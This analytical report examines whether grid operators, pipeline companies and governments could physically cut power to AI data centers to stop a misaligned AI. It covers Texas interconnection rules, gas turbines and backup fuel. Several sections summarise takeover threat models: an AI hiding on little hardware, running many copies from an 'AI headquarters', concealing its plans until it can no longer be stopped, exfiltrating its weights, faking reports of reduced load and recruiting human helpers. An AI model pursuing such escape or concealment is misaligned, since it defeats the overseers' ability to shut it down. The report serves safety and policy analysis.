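The people who run a site's private generation often work for several companies. Williams, a pipeline company, is building the Bowling Green plant under a ten-year contract to supply Meta with energy. VoltaGrid will supply the engines at OpenAI's Frontier campus in Texas. Anthropic took over orders for up to 1.7 GW of gas generators in September 2026, but National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze* reports that the company still prefers to rent generation from others. A power supplier's staff could shut down such a site even if the AI company's managers had been fooled.

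In some ways a private switch is better. The people who run a site know what is on it, and they can shut the site down without a hearing or a blackout in the next town. But they lose money if the alarm is false. At Thomas's estimate of revenue, each day of downtime costs about $30 million per gigawatt, and a supplier that cut off its customer on a suspicion might never get another contract. A private switch also doesn't protect the public if the company's leaders are the problem.

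Governments have the most control before a plant is built. Texas paused permit approvals for data center gas plants for two months in 2026, and by November data centers there had permits for about 26 GW. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to pause new permits but says she has no power to stop data centers that already have theirs. Ohio now has a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, with no public hearing. Public controls can also encourage companies to leave the grid. In 2025, Texas passed a law that lets ERCOT disconnect users above 75 MW when the grid is under stress, and Thomas suggests the law may have sped up the move to private generation.

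### What would have to be true for the check to disappear

Both checks would be gone only if all of the following were true at enough sites to keep a dangerous AI system running:

1. The sites can run without the grid.
2. Nobody outside can cut off their fuel, because they store or produce enough themselves or because people no longer control the suppliers.
3. Nobody inside can open the breakers by hand, or nobody is willing to.
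4. No government can force its way in.
5. Machines can do all the repairs and make all the parts, including new chips.

The first four conditions would end people's ability to disconnect an AI, and the fifth would end the AI's dependence on human upkeep. The Sterling site already meets the first, and other sites will follow, but it doesn't meet the second because its turbines need gas from outside. The fourth would require a government too weak, frightened or compromised to send police to a known address. No data center today meets the fifth.

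But the argument from gradual removal doesn't need all five. People could lose control even with a working breaker at every site, if reaching it and getting permission to open it took longer than the AI system needed to copy itself elsewhere. A utility can open a breaker from its control room in seconds, but to cut power at an off-grid site, a government might have to find the right company, get a court order and send someone there.

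## The case that the check would fail even with power in human hands

Some writers on AI risk think a misaligned AI could win even if private generation never spreads and people keep control of every power plant, substation and breaker. They give four main reasons: the system may run on too little hardware for people to find, it may have too many copies to shut down, it may behave well until it no longer needs people, and people may not want to switch it off.

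### Too little hardware to find

People can cut the power to a site only if they can find it. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, thinks a dangerous system may not need a conspicuous site. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, but that someone will eventually discover a different learning algorithm that will. He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm is possible, since one basic design was enough to invent farming, computers and rockets.

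Byrnes guesses that AI as capable and fast as a person would need about one gaming graphics card, which draws a few hundred watts. He thinks that would be enough to train the system as well as run it, because it would use a new algorithm that needs a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system. He thinks it would help only a little if governments knew where all the giant data centers were and what they were running.

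People would also have little time to react. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run of a few weeks. A utility would see nothing unusual in its demand figures. Even if it blacked out a whole country to stop one graphics card, a battery or a solar panel would keep the card running.

If Byrnes is right about the hardware, the power to disconnect is close to useless. But nobody has built such a system, and he bases his guess largely on opinions about what the brain computes. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after they could have been invented, though he gives wheels on suitcases as one example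 of this happening. The argument applies much less to the training of today's largest models, which takes place at sites visible from orbit.

### Too many copies to switch off

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, makes an argument that requires neither superintelligence nor a new algorithm. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines an AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training a system like this takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever trains it can run a great many copies. Karnofsky adapts estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, assuming that the system arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and each copy then needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second:

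$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}.$$

The computing power used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. For comparison, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. The estimate appears in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an answer on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

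Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug the servers, making things harder for the AI. If a revolt became obvious early, people could shut down or attack the few sites that held most of the servers and drastically reduce the number of AI copies. The copies would therefore first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run safely. Human allies could buy or rent it in their own names. The copies could also stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of useful work. If AI already operated many military drones, the copies might openly defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

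Karnofsky thinks strict limits on the number of AI systems wouldn't remove the danger. A single system could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some people, and earn money to rent more servers. To outsiders, the operation might look like a small firm running trading strategies.

But a large headquarters is hard to hide. Running 300 million copies at once takes hardware on the scale of the cluster that trained the system, and a similar amount of power. Karnofsky suggests the copies could go underground, but underground servers still need power lines and cooling. Splitting the copies among many rented sites is more plausible, because the AI system would look like an ordinary customer at each one. If people discovered the plot, they could still shut down the big data centers and leave the system with far fewer copies. That would be a real setback, though perhaps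 not a permanent one, since Karnofsky thinks even a few copies could start again.

### Waiting until the power no longer matters

A misaligned AI has good reason to behave well while people can disconnect it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just pull the plug?*, another answer on their book's website, that a smarter-than-human AI would "bide its time and conceal its plans" until people could no longer respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, the AI could already be running elsewhere, perhaps in a rogue state's data center or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers.

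Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to start out using human infrastructure and to keep using it for as long as necessary. It could, for instance, use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it was completely self-sufficient. As Cotra describes it in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, self-sufficiency includes maintaining the power plants that the AI runs on.

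On this account, an AI system depends on human upkeep until late in a takeover, but the people who do that work have no reason to stop.

As evidence that people would miss or ignore the danger, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI companies had repeatedly observed models planning to steal their own weights, the files that make up a model. The companies explained each incident away by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived, which may sometimes have been true. The incidents also fit poorly with patient deception, since these models revealed their plans. A more capable model might hide its plans better, but its behavior would then look the same as a harmless model's, so the argument is hard to test.

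Waiting is risky for the AI too. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a system that plans to wait ten years has to make sure it, or a successor with the same goals, will still be running by then. This risk gives it a reason to escape early, when it is less capable and more likely to make a mistake.

### People who want to keep the power on

An AI system may not need to deceive anyone if people have their own reasons to keep it running. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit people with threats and lies, but also with sincere promises that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the models run in corporate data centers, and that it is hard to get companies to switch off something that brings in revenue. The writer Gregory Stock goes further, claiming in Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream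 of!'* that a superintelligence would have no need to enslave people because they already serve it willingly.

Dependence is harder to overcome than persuasion or payment. If an AI system bribes one technician, another can open the breaker, and if it persuades the management of one company, a government may still be able to step in. But dependence can affect everyone at once, including the government, and the harm from a shutdown would be real, as in MIRI's example of the hospital.

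### Sourbut's six properties

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can’t we just unplug it?* after officials at the British foreign ministry asked him more or less that question. He mostly leaves aside why an AI might resist a shutdown and lists six properties that can make any system hard to unplug:

- **Rapidity:** the system gains power faster than people can react, like a flash flood.
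- **Imperceptibility:** people notice too late how powerful the system has become, or that it is working toward something harmful. A coup by trusted officers is an example.
- **Robustness:** the system has no single point where a failure would stop it, like the internet or a decentralized insurgency.
- **Dependence:** people rely on the system, so switching it off would do a lot of damage, as with a large bank.
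- **Defence:** the system can fight back or deter an attempt to stop it, for example with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection.
- **Expansionism:** the system copies itself, spreads or grows, like an invasive species. This often helps it gain the other properties.

Sourbut's "dependence" is people's dependence on the AI, the reverse of the AI's dependence on human upkeep. The four arguments match his list fairly well:

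| Argument | Main properties | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Too little hardware | Rapidity, and imperceptibility of the system's power | That people could disconnect the system |
| Too many copies | Robustness, expansionism and eventually defence | That people could disconnect all of it, though early on they could shut down most copies |
| Waiting | Imperceptibility of the system's aims | At first, only that people would disconnect it; after an escape, that they could |
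| People who want it running | Dependence | Only that people would disconnect it |

Sourbut thinks that a system with enough of any one of these properties could become very hard to unplug. He expects people's dependence on AI to cause trouble first, as much from emotional attachment as from economic need, so he sees large risks in letting people treat AI systems as friends or partners. Developers also have a commercial interest in making products that customers rely on and that rarely go down. If he is right, the check may first fail because people are unwilling to use switches that still work. He thinks defence, expansionism and hidden aims are more likely to come later, with AI that understands its own situation.

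The remedies differ too. More control over electricity would do almost nothing about a graphics card in somebody's basement. But if the main obstacle is the damage a shutdown would cause, people can reduce that damage in advance, for example by making sure that hospitals can work without the AI. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca, that building an off-switch means having the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict AI development if the political will exists. He said the will doesn't exist yet. Building the capability wouldn't create that will, but it would let governments act sooner if they changed their minds.

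### How long a small system would need people

Byrnes also rejects the claim that an AI system would have to keep people alive to maintain its power supply. He writes that AI could wipe out humanity and rebuild on its own after very little preparation, especially if the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems, as he expects.

One of the post's readers disagreed, even after granting that a superintelligence might need very few chips. The reader argued that however fast the AI learned, it couldn't know things it had no way of finding out yet. Developing technology to replace today's long supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments, and until then the AI would rely on human infrastructure. If it wrecked civilization first, it would also wreck the trade that supplies parts for its robots. The reader guessed that recovering would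 take at least 300 to 3,000 years.

Byrnes replied with a deliberately simple case. Everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. They collect more panels and chips from houses and data centers, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. Byrnes said solar cells can work for 30 years and cited reports of graphics chips lasting for decades, and he expected the AI to keep its chips cool and free of dust. Making new chips would take much longer. But he thought a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than the present one, which companies have optimized for cost. For example, the AI could draw circuits with electron-beam machines, which are slow but much easier to build, and fill warehouses with them.

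The reader answered that the AI would lose power within two weeks, citing two Reddit comments, one of them from a forum about surviving zombies. The comments were about the grid, and Byrnes had included the solar panel so that the AI would not depend on the grid. Byrnes admitted that home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but thought that a good electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and common parts. The reader then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

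The time it takes to build robots and factories still matters. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that producing millions of humanoid robots will take years even after someone develops perfect ones, and that building a complex factory from scratch takes longer than training an AI system. An AI system that wants to grow quickly would therefore do better with human industry intact. The reader concluded that controls inside AI companies are more useful if an escaped copy can't do much on its own for a while. However, the delay doesn't help people find the chips they would need to disconnect.

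Byrnes's case for rebuilding also relies on his guess about hardware. One comment in the discussion acknowledged that some people think controlling each robot in real time would take around 10,000 high-quality chips, in which case the AI might not find enough of them to rebuild. At the Abilene campus's 2.94 kW per accelerator, 10,000 chips would draw about 29 MW for each robot, far more than the AI could get from rooftop solar panels and car batteries.

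## Who can disconnect a data center from the grid, and what keeps running

A gigawatt data center needs permission to connect to the grid, and that permission comes with conditions on who may disconnect it, for what reason and how fast. Regulators and grid operators wrote nearly all of these conditions to keep the grid from running short of power. They want the site to stop drawing grid power, and they mostly don't mind if its chips keep running on diesel generators.

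### Getting permission to connect

A data center developer first applies to the local utility, whose engineers study whether the nearby lines can carry the extra load and what would happen if one of them failed. If the study is favorable, the developer signs an agreement and puts up money, and the utility builds the substation and any new lines. Factories make large power transformers to order, and buyers have recently had to wait two years or more for one.

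The limit on how much power a data center can draw is often local. Mughees and colleagues point out that a region with plenty of electricity may have little to spare where a campus wants to connect, because the nearby lines, transformers and power plants can't safely support the added demand.

Texas has the most extreme queue of large users asking to connect to the grid. Their requests totaled 438 GW by June 2026, as Walton reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). By late July the total was 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The most the ERCOT grid has ever supplied at once is 91 GW, on July 22, 2026. Many of the requests will not lead to a connection, partly because developers can apply in several places for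 one project.

ERCOT responded by grouping the more advanced projects into a single study called Batch Zero. To stay in it, a developer had to post $50,000 of security per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. About 205 GW of projects looked eligible. ERCOT planned to publish the results in April 2027 and then give each project a yearly allowance of power for 2028 through 2032. A developer who joined in 2026 could expect to wait about two years for the first megawatt and possibly six for the last.

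### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators to audit every data center in the queue and to let no more of them connect until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers had to disclose information including their financing, power and water use, any on-site power plants, and who owns and controls the project. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero the same day.

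In September, while the pause was still on, the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted connection standards for large users that were looser than those it had proposed in March. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power. The separate pause on environmental permits ended in November, after ERCOT said it had finished gathering information on how the sites would affect their neighbors, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By then Abbott had lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws.

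ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December 10 and present it to the commission a week later. About 95 percent of the projects had answered its survey of more than 250 questions. But KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six of more than 400 had indicated they would let ERCOT publish their answers. Some seemed reluctant to reveal their exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county.

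The pause is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants electricity to serve as a check on AI. With a single letter, a governor halted the connection of new data centers in the fastest-growing market in the United States, and the state now knows much more about who owns the planned sites. But the governor didn't ask what the computers would run, and the letter didn't affect data centers already on the grid. It also gave developers another reason to avoid the grid. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider ways to start up without ERCOT's approval.

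### Who may order a disconnection

Several parties can cut grid power to a running data center. The speeds below are rough, except for the 30-minute figure, which comes from Texas rules.

| Who decides | Usual legal ground | How fast | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Control of the site's own breakers | Seconds to minutes | Grid power, batteries and generators |
| Utility | Dangerous equipment, unpaid bills or an instruction from the grid operator | Seconds, once it has decided | Grid power |
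| Grid operator | A shortage or instability on the grid | Minutes; 30 minutes at some Texas sites beside power plants | Grid power, usually through the utility |
| State regulator | Broken connection rules | Days to months | New connections, or grid power after a formal order |
| National government | Emergency powers over electricity | Hours to days | Whatever the order covers, so far only grid power |

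Texas has the most detailed rules for large users. They are in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, usually called SB 6, which took effect in June 2025. One provision covers firm load shed, the deliberate blackouts a grid operator orders as a last resort. If a site connects to the high-voltage grid after December 31, 2025, the utility must be able to cut its load during such an emergency and must install any equipment this requires before connecting it. The utility should coordinate with the customer where feasible. Some critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities are exempt.

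ERCOT can also act before the blackouts start. When it has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it may direct a utility to make a large site either run its backup generators or reduce its load, but only if the site's generators can carry at least half of its demand. This makes sense for protecting the grid, since those sites can leave it with the least disruption. But they are the wrong sites to target as a check on AI, because cutting their grid power stops the fewest chips.

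Under a third provision, ERCOT pays users of 75 MW or more to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice, which suits an event that can be forecast, such as a heat wave.

In all the compulsory cases, ERCOT instructs the utility, and the utility deals with the site. POWER Magazine reports that the commission's chairman has asked the legislature to clarify whether the commission can require large computing sites to take curtailment instructions directly from ERCOT. Such a requirement would remove a step at which the utility could hesitate.

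Sites that share a grid connection with an existing power plant face stricter terms. In July 2026, Texas's utility commission ruled on a 260 MW AI data center that a developer plans to build with Google beside a wind farm in Armstrong County. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the site must disconnect completely from the ERCOT system within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning "when practicable." Construction Dive reports that the order provides for opening a physical breaker if necessary.

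One of the companies' two main objections was that another data center of about the same size already shared the wind farm's connection and had to shut down in an emergency. Together, the two sites would have to give up about 525 MW, although the wind farm can produce at most 265.5 MW. ERCOT replied that if it accepted this reasoning, a company could pair a huge data center with a small generator and leave most of the load beyond ERCOT's control. The other objection was that such fast shutdowns would damage servers and lose data. The commission sided with ERCOT on both points and treated the risk of damage as a tradeoff for a faster connection. The conditions also bind any future owner of the site.

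Even these terms allow the chips to keep running. ERCOT's *Current Status of Net-Metering Arrangements Involving Existing Generators* (2026) describes the same 30-minute condition at two earlier sites, one of them a 760 MW data center beside a gas plant in Freestone County. Both must reduce their use or switch to backup generation. White & Case suggests that mandatory shutdowns may encourage developers to install longer-lasting batteries or leave the grid.

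None of these powers depends on what the computers are doing. If ERCOT learned on a mild spring afternoon that a model had escaped its developer's control, SB 6 would not let it disconnect the site, because the grid would have plenty of power. A governor or president could try to use broader emergency powers. A utility would probably want a written order before it cut off its largest customer.

### Federal rules and the Irish approach

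US states have traditionally controlled how electricity users connect to the grid, but the federal government has started to step in. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider rules for users above 20 MW that connect to the transmission system, including a rule to speed up connection studies for those that accept curtailment. In December 2025, the commission ordered the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant.

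During a war or a shortage, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary changes to how power companies generate and deliver electricity. The Department of Energy has already used it to let grid operators call on data centers' backup generators.

Ireland has gone further in making data centers responsible for their own supply, because they used about 22 percent of its metered electricity in 2024. Since 2021, its energy regulator has told the grid companies to consider whether a data center applying for a connection can reduce its demand on request when electricity is short. Under a policy adopted in December 2025, a new data center must also provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity it asks for. This protects Irish households from shortages. It may also produce data centers that can run indefinitely without the grid, if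 their generators are on site and wired to operate while disconnected from it.

### What happens after the breaker opens

When a utility opens the last incoming breaker at an ordinary data center, the UPS batteries can typically carry the load for five to fifteen minutes. The diesel generators usually take over in well under a minute, so there is time to try again if a few engines don't start.

After that, the fuel supply limits how long the generators can run. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers for reliability, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for 24 to 48 hours. Most also have contracts for emergency deliveries.

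For a site that draws 1 GW, a day is a lot of diesel. A gallon holds about 40 kWh of energy as heat, and a large generator turns roughly 37 percent of that into electricity, or about 15 kWh. So in 24 hours the site would burn

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h}}{15\ \text{kWh per gallon}} = 1.6\ \text{million gallons}.$$

A large road tanker carries about 8,000 gallons, so the site would need 200 loads a day, or one every seven minutes. A two-day supply would fill nearly five Olympic swimming pools. Operators could stretch the fuel by running fewer chips. At a tenth of full power, 20 tankers a day would be enough, and the stored fuel would last almost three weeks.

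Some AI sites have much less backup than this. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the local grid was reliable enough for its Fairwater site in Atlanta to do without on-site generators and UPS systems for the AI chips. For training, a brief outage may cost less than a gigawatt of diesel generators that rarely run. If the utility cut off such a site, the chips would stop almost immediately. Grid disconnection therefore works better on sites that mainly do training than on sites that answer users' requests, which have more reason to keep backup power because even a short interruption is a problem.

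### Data centers in grid emergencies

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, analyzed the sudden loss of about 1,500 MW of data center demand in Northern Virginia in July 2024. After equipment on a 230-kilovolt line failed, automatic switches kept trying to put the line back into service, causing six faults in 82 seconds that affected some 60 connection points. Each fault made the voltage dip. Some data centers' uninterruptible power supplies count these dips and, if there are several within a minute, switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand.

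The sites kept running without the grid for several hours, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*, a Russian trade report. This amounted to an unplanned test of what a utility could achieve by disconnecting them, and losing the grid had very little effect on the computers.

*PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports a loss of 3.8 GW in the larger incident of July 22, 2026, while other accounts say just over 3 GW. *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (theenergynewsbeat, 2026) repeats a local television report that lights flickered for about ten minutes from Chicago to Boston and Miami. There was no widespread blackout.

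Shutting down many AI sites at once could disrupt the grid. Power plants can't reduce their output instantly, so voltage and frequency rise when a large load disappears. The July 2026 loss was about 3 percent of PJM's demand at the time, and the grid remained stable. A government that cut off every large data center in Virginia in the same second would put everyone else's electricity at greater risk. It would do better to disconnect the sites in stages over perhaps an hour, although that would give an AI system at the last site some warning.

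Regulators are now trying to keep data centers from disconnecting accidentally during grid disturbances. Texas adopted standards for this in July 2026, as Webb reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (2026), and PJM is considering its own. These rules require equipment to tolerate a brief dip in voltage, but they wouldn't stop a utility from deliberately opening a breaker to disconnect a data center.

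During the winter storm of January 2026, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders that allowed grid operators to have data centers and other large users run their backup generators, leaving more grid power for everyone else. The department issued more orders for PJM's region during the heat wave around July 4. These covered sites of 50 MW or more with backup generation, according to *Largest US power grid PJM escalates emergency actions to avoid blackouts* (theenergynewsbeat, 2026). The blogger kilovar1959 writes that this was the third time that year that PJM had requested and received such authority (*The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days*, 2026). PJM warned data centers that it might need them to switch to backup power, but ServerNews reports that it never asked them to.

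These episodes have given grid operators some useful practice, and they now have a procedure for disconnecting large data centers from the grid and the legal authority to use it. But the procedure relies on working backup generators, and nobody has yet used federal emergency powers to leave a data center without power.

### Cutting load on request

A data center can also reduce its power use without leaving the grid. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the company Emerald AI used software to slow or pause jobs on a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips. This cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours during high demand, while keeping the more urgent jobs within agreed limits.

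The trial shows that AI computing can be flexible, but it was small and used cooperative software to keep the service acceptable, whereas someone trying to stop a misaligned AI wants the service to end. An AI system that can interfere with the software that slows the jobs may be able to report a reduction that hasn't happened, though the utility's meter would show the actual demand. Operators can also lower one site's demand by moving its work to another site, which helps the local grid but doesn't stop the model.

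Sites that serve users are less flexible. Mughees and colleagues note that operators generally can't delay individual requests without making the service too slow. Power prices also give them little reason to cut back. Thomas's revenue estimate implies that an AI data center earns roughly $1,140–1,370 per megawatt-hour, while wholesale power in PJM normally costs around $40. During the July heat wave, the price rose above $2,000 in parts of Northern Virginia, high enough to make stopping worthwhile for a site that paid the market price. But such prices are rare, and many large users buy their power under long-term contracts.

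### How long a grid cut lasts

Disconnecting a data center from the grid stops a dangerous model quickly only if the site has little or no backup power. At an ordinary data center, generators with full fuel tanks can run the chips for another day or two, or longer if the operator runs only some of them. That is more than enough time for an AI system to escape. If its files total a terabyte and the site has a spare network connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying them elsewhere would take about 13 minutes, so people would need to cut the network cables before cutting the power.

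The delay would also give officials a day or two to get a court order, find someone who knows the site's switchgear, and go in to shut down the generators. A site that has lost its grid connection needs constant fuel deliveries by truck to keep running at full power, and police can block the road with a few cars. Opening the grid breaker is therefore a good first step if people are willing to enter the site and finish the shutdown. It is much less useful against a site with its own gas plant, because the fuel arrives by pipeline.

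## On-site gas turbines and the pipelines behind them

A data center with its own gas plant can keep running after the utility disconnects it, but only while gas keeps arriving. Natural gas is hard to store in bulk, so these sites mostly burn it as it arrives. If the pipeline company closes a valve, a site with no other fuel stops within hours, whereas an ordinary data center that loses grid power can run on diesel for a day or two. A private gas plant can therefore make a site quicker to shut down, if the pipeline company is willing to act.

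### How the plant works

Most on-site plants use gas turbines. A turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft that drives a generator. ProEnergy, a company in Missouri, converts retired General Electric jet engines into gas-turbine generators of up to 50 MW each, and xAI has installed eight of them at its plant in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas, but it takes longer to build. *The POWER Interview* (Patel, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the power company NRG announced a 1.2 GW combined-cycle plant in Texas, backed by a 15-year contract.

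Other sites use reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a truck's. Cleanview reports that the permit for OpenAI's Frontier campus in Texas covers 620 engines with a total capacity of 2,582 MW, or about 4 MW each. The first permit, for 210 engines, covered less than half of what the campus needs. The third option is fuel cells, in which gas and air react on opposite sides of a ceramic plate and produce a current.

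A site without a grid connection needs spare machines. Suppose a 1 GW data center has exactly twenty 50 MW turbines, and each is in working order 95 percent of the time. The chance that all of them are working at once is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so the plant would fall short nearly two-thirds of the time. With 24 turbines, up to four can be out of service without affecting the chips, and the plant falls short only about 0.6 percent of the time, or roughly 50 hours a year. This assumes that the turbines break down independently. A hard freeze or a loss of gas pressure can stop many of them together, and then the spares don't help.

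Batteries smooth out sudden swings in AI power demand by absorbing surplus power when the load drops and releasing it when the load returns. On the public grid, many power plants share the adjustment, but an isolated site has only a few generators. They speed up when the load drops and slow down when it returns, and either change can cause their protective equipment to shut them off.

The batteries also provide some backup. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counts 720 Tesla Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026. A Russian news report, *SpaceX установила аккумуляторы Tesla Megapack на $250 млн на площадке будущего дата-центра* (2026), gives the manufacturer's figure of more than 3.9 megawatt-hours for each. Together they can store about 2,800 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 1.2 GW site for a little over two hours if they started full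 and could discharge that fast.

### Colossus 2 and Abilene

SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, runs the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and powers it with a gas plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes how the company brought in portable turbines because the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity in time. Mississippi had decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. The plant's capacity was then about 1,775 MW. Officials who don't know how many turbines a site has can't easily tell whether cutting its grid power would shut it down.

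The company has agreed to remove the 69 turbines over a year and build a permanent plant. Mississippi approved 41 turbines for it in March, with a total capacity of 1.2 GW, and the state's permit board upheld the approval after a hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

The NAACP sued in April, arguing that the company was running a power plant without the required permits. In June, the US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Gaffney, it argued that shutting down Colossus 2's power source would threaten AI innovation and national security. On October 30, a federal judge let the case go ahead and found that the turbines didn't qualify for the exemption for mobile equipment. The state regulator responded that the order didn't bind it because it wasn't a party to the case,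 according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. When the judge issued the order, more than six months after the NAACP sued, she still hadn't ruled on the group's request for a preliminary injunction. Courts can move much faster in an emergency, but in this pollution dispute, with the turbines in plain view, the federal government still argued for keeping the power on.

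At the end of November, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said the connection would add "almost a gigawatt" to the existing power. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) notes that TVA didn't confirm that figure. SpaceX plans to keep the gas plant as the main source while the grid's share grows, according to company documents cited in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网*. If both supplies work as planned, outsiders who wanted to stop the site would have to cut the gas and the grid together, then wait for the batteries to run down.

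Abilene depends much more on the grid. Crusoe built a 300 MW turbine plant there because the utility couldn't yet supply enough power, according to *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026). Cleanview puts the plant at 360 MW. In September 2026, Crusoe was serving the first 1.2 GW of the campus with a mix of grid and on-site power while it waited for more grid capacity. The plant covers 25 to 30 percent of that 1.2 GW, so the utility can still stop most of the chips, at least until Crusoe finishes the larger gas plant.

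### From the site valve to the well

Gas reaches a site through a lateral line, a branch from a main pipeline. A meter and a shutoff valve usually stand where the line enters the property. Different companies run each stage of the supply.

| Stage | Who usually runs it | What stopping the flow there would do |
|---|---|---|
| Site valve and fuel equipment | The site operator or the power company it has hired | Stop this plant only |
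| Lateral line | A pipeline company or gas utility, sometimes the plant's owner | Stop this plant and anyone else on the branch |
| Main pipeline and compressor stations | A pipeline company | Reduce or end supply to towns and power plants along the line |
| Processing plant | A gas processing company | Reduce supply across a region |
| Wells and the small pipes that collect their gas | Oil and gas producers | Very little at any one site |

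*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), an official inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC into that winter's Texas blackouts, includes a primer on the gas network. The United States has about 300,000 miles of gas transmission pipeline and more than 1,400 compressor stations, which keep the gas moving. Pipeline companies monitor pressure and flow from control rooms and can start or stop some of the equipment remotely. Processing plants remove water and other unwanted substances from the raw gas. Workers called gaugers may drive many miles a day to check dozens of wells.

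Only the first two stages are much use for stopping a particular data center. Gas from thousands of wells mixes in the pipelines, so closing one well has almost no effect on any one customer. Shutting a main pipeline in winter could leave a city without heat. Someone who wanted to stop a data center from outside would need the help of the company that runs its lateral, or of both companies if the site has two laterals.

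That company would need a reason to act. Most interstate pipeline companies sell transportation and don't own the gas they carry. Customers can buy interruptible service, which the company provides only when it has room, or reserve capacity under a firm contract. An AI company that has spent billions on chips will presumably want a firm contract. A gas leak would justify closing the valve at once, but a pipeline company that closed it because it suspected a problem with the customer's software would risk a very expensive lawsuit. The president can redirect gas after declaring a supply emergency, but the law that allows this was written for gas shortages.

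Responsibility is also split among agencies. FERC regulates interstate pipelines, and the Railroad Commission of Texas regulates pipelines within that state. A third organization, ERCOT, runs the Texas grid. Its staff know the most about the data centers joining that grid but have no authority over the data centers' gas supply.

### How long a site could run without the pipeline

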